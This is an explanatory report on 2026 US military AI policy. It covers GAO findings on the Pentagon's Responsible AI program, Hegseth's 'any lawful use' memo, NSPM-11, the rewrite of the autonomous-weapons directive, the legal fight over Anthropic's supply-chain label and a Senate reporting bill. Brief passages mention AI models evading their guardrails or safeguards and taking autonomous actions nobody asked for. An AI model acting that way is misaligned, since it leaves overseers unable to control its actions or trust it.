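| Secrecy could lead to misuse of AI | An anonymous former military official |
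| Removing leaders' names damages trust | Savan Kong, by name |

Kong, who now runs an AI startup, was the Pentagon's first chief experience officer. He accepted that new teams reorganize, but told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He and others argued that companies, Congress and the troops who depend on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for them. The former military official raised a safety concern, saying that AI now plays such a large part in planning and carrying out missions that, without transparency, people could misuse it or apply it to the wrong task.

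In its November 13 announcement, 11 days before Vincent's story, the department said that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". That may well be true, but it doesn't answer her questions, since soldiers can keep using Maven without outsiders knowing who is responsible for it. The department may have had a security reason for removing the names, but Vincent's story doesn't mention one.

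### Empty posts in the Responsible AI program

Congress has more power than a reporter to get such information, and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had published some of it a month earlier, on October 14, 2026. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers the Pentagon's Responsible AI program. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review in 2024.

As of February 2026, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose job is to build trust in the Pentagon's AI, had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. A 2023 memo authorized the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move under Michael, who had described his recruiting binge two months earlier. These figures don't show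 how many of the seven vacancies date from the departures of 2025.

In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete. The working council that coordinates Responsible AI work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risks. Matthew Johnson had described a similar government-wide effort to Vincent in October 2024, so the CDAO's help to other agencies may have partly displaced coordination inside the Pentagon.

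Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The gap began under Biden and ended in the month of Feinberg's memo, so the reorganization can't have caused it. The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and the auditors warned that it could lapse again.

GAO also surveyed 10 military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. It collected the answers between June 12 and August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey closed on the day Feinberg signed his memo, so it describes conditions before the move. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system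 after deployment. However, all 10 organizations had taken at least a first step on governance, and nine had created or begun to create oversight bodies.

Six respondents had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Finding risks is part of the program's purpose, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign, and the four who reported none may not have looked as hard. GAO cautioned that 10 projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding instructions.

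The vacancies could slow adoption as well as weaken oversight. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. Plumb made much the same argument in 2024. Hegseth, however, said in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

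GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, still open in May 2026, on coordinating AI work and planning its AI workforce. The department agreed by email to the two new recommendations. It had carried out neither by October 22 and didn't respond when NPR asked when it would.

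## New rules for military AI and for the companies that supply it

Hegseth's remark about "imperfect alignment" also appears in the six-page AI strategy memo he signed on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend, so he was asking the military to accept some risk of misbehavior in exchange for speed. In the memo, he also ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and changed what the department meant by Responsible AI.

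### Hegseth's January strategy

Hegseth's single paragraph on Responsible AI comes near the end, under a heading in which he rejects "utopian idealism" in favor of "hard-nosed realism". The first of his two demands there was for models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying models.

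Hegseth also called for models free from "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a company's list of things its customers may not do with its product. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. This language prevents suppliers from adding their own limits to those in the law.

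Reliability and human control had been central to Responsible AI, but neither demand concerns them. Hegseth didn't repeal the department's five ethical principles, and the memo doesn't mention them. But he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which weakened the older guidance.

Hegseth also told Emil Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing, certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring among the areas with obstacles. He made no exception for DoD Directive 3000.09 or the ethical principles. Both are department policy, not law, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of them. The January memo doesn't require the written findings and prompt reports that Biden's framework required for waivers.

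Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were meant to show the new speed. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents were for general use across the department, but others were much closer to combat. Agent Network would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) The CDAO was to measure how fast the projects deployed their systems, how much people used them and how they affected missions. Continued funding for AI efforts would depend largely on usage and mission impact. Hegseth didn't ask for a measure of errors, so a program manager had more to gain from deploying early than from finding faults.

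### The four policies of NSPM-11

Trump's June 5 memorandum applied to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies as well as the Pentagon. The White House text sets out four policies:

- **Adoption:** Agencies must look for missions where AI can help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** They should draw on commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may customize or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
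- **Assurance:** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can block or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

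To enforce the four policies, Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with them. This includes contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, which means the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as testing or sharing intelligence on threats, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

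The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern. Because the policies are so broad, a company could in principle lose its contracts for supplying unreliable models as well as for restricting their use. Suppliers would at least know what they had to do if agencies turned the four policies into contract requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that it expected agencies to do so.

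### How NSPM-11 differs from NSM-25

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that would cover Biden's framework of prohibited and high-impact uses.

| Point | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific prohibitions, some of them conditional | Three general ones, on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Human judgment over weapons | Left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09; required human involvement in steps critical to nuclear decisions | Orders an update of the directive and holds commanders accountable; the public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons |
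| Risk reviews | Required a written assessment and realistic testing before a high-impact use | Requires testing but leaves most details to later policies |
| Vendors' power to limit use | No comparable rule | No company may be able to prevent the use of a system troops depend on |

The prohibitions changed most. The old framework's prohibitions were narrow, but they applied whether or not another law barred the same practice. The new memorandum has no equivalent for most of them, and its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little because such surveillance was already illegal.

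How much the risk reviews changed is less clear. Trump ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. It was due by September 3, 2026, and was to follow the rules for ordinary government systems as closely as appropriate. A joint strategy on AI risk and a set of standard testing methods were due a month later. Strict versions of these documents could restore much of what the framework required. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain limits that the public can't see.

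### Four readings of the change

Trump justified the memorandum by arguing that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and allowed "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The point about vendors has some support in Vincent's reporting that Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on highly restricted classified networks, which left the government exposed when it fell out with the company.

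The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker, at least as applied to NSM-25. The White House gave no example of a project that the rules had delayed. The Pentagon may never have fully applied the rules, so they can't explain much of the delay, and Task Force Lima had pointed to more practical obstacles, such as a lack of computing power.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that Trump's text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The criticism is fair for prohibited uses, where the memorandum replaced specific bans with general promises. It is less certain for testing, which depends largely on policies that officials had not yet written in June.

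In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (*Arms Control Today*, 2026), Michael Klare saw more caution in the new policy. He pointed to NSPM-11's testing requirements, its surveillance ban and its power to end contracts, and to a June 2 executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. In his account, officials had become more worried about models that got around their guardrails, Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, and companies that wanted a say in how the military used their products.

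Klare and EPIC can both be right, because Klare compared the 2026 directives with Trump's 2025 policy, while EPIC objected to the loss of safeguards that NSPM-11 removed. NSPM-11 contains more on testing than Executive Order 14179 did, but it also drops most of Biden's specific limits. Klare's argument is weakest on contracts. The power to end them restrains companies, and using it against a company that refuses to allow some use of its AI may remove a restraint on the military.

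*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits parts of the memorandum, identifies shortcomings and proposes next steps for Congress. A role for Congress makes sense because Trump replaced Biden's rules by signing a memorandum, and a later president could replace his the same way.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

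Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and told him to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline or what a new version would contain.

The last publicly known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Kathleen Hicks approved that January. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and its guidelines are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A person doesn't necessarily have to approve every strike.

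For DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 15, 2026), Vincent obtained a letter to Hegseth in which Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the rewrite. She noted that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its reviews. That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the old process was too slow or too lenient.

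Gallego (2026) wrote that the existing procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, operates only within a defined area, lets people stop it, and withstands an enemy's attempts to manipulate it. He warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an ally might restrict American access to its bases after such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by tampering with a poorly tested system.

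Gallego asked for answers by June 26. Vincent's story leaves out his question about whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. His letter identifies real risks but doesn't show that an update would weaken the safeguards, since Hegseth hadn't yet published one.

Some specialists wanted the update for reasons unrelated to speed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the official definition should include it. This would extend the policy beyond drones and missiles to programs that help run a battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues more modestly for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

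The directive matters more as the Pentagon buys more autonomous weapons. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2, 2026) describes a memo about the planned command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Officials planned to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1. They said Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had if Congress didn't pass the necessary legislation. The story doesn't mention the directive, which would govern many of the command's weapons.

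### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" policy led to a public fight within weeks. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26.

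The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The label usually applies to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

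According to Klare, Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. There is a good argument for this, since elected officials and the commanders under them answer for military decisions, and a unit can't plan around a tool that its supplier might restrict. Anthropic wanted limits on two uses that it considered unacceptable even if lawful. The disagreement is sharpest over weapons. Directive 3000.09 is an important safeguard there, but Hegseth can rewrite it, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" can't count on it staying the same for the life of its contract.

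Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in the summer of 2026. On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority relied on a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by that law.

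Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

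A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief in support of a rehearing. Vincent reported on it in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The signers included Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, who had presented NSM-25 to the public two years earlier. They made three main arguments:

- The security finding was a pretext, because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification.
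- The Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public comments and policy positions, which would warn other contractors to keep quiet.
- The Pentagon never explained why it needed a capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use one lawfully.

The argument about pretext depends on two dates that Vincent's story doesn't distinguish. She writes that Hegseth "officially designated" Anthropic in February, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, he announced the decision then and made the formal determination on March 3. The gap of several days is consistent with the officials' claim that the decision came before the reasons. It doesn't prove bad faith, because officials often announce a decision and complete the paperwork afterward.

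Vincent explained clearly why the ruling matters beyond Anthropic. The officials told the court that Congress had given it exclusive jurisdiction over these designations, so the court's interpretation applies nationwide. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors. But Vincent's story describes the arguments in the officials' brief at length and includes almost none of the majority's reasoning, and the Pentagon didn't comment before she published. A reader of that story alone would have trouble understanding why two judges sided with the government.

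The strongest point for Anthropic's supporters is that the Pentagon could have responded to the company's terms by choosing another supplier instead of declaring Anthropic a security risk. It had plenty of alternatives, since eight companies agreed in May to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The designation went further than a decision not to buy Claude, because it also kept Claude out of contractors' work for the department.

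The full court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on the legal site Lawfare on November 20. He thought a rehearing was likely because, in three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic would win.

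### A Senate bill on frontier AI contractors

While the courts considered how far the Pentagon could punish a supplier, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed reporting rules for all major AI contractors. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue the rules, Vincent reported on October 8 in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

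The rules would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The four contracts the department announced in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, so they could qualify if the threshold counts a contract's maximum value. Whether they would qualify is less clear if only actual spending counts.

Companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They would also have to report past cases of a model evading safeguards or taking autonomous actions nobody asked for. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior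 once they knew it was material.

The sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for supporting the bill. Banks wanted to stop insider threats and keep adversaries from stealing American technology. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The provisions in Vincent's story fit Banks's aim more closely. The Pentagon would learn a great deal about its suppliers, and the reports on model behavior could help it decide when a system isn't safe to use. But the provisions wouldn't restore Biden's limits on what the military may do with a model or settle whether a company may set its own limits. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.
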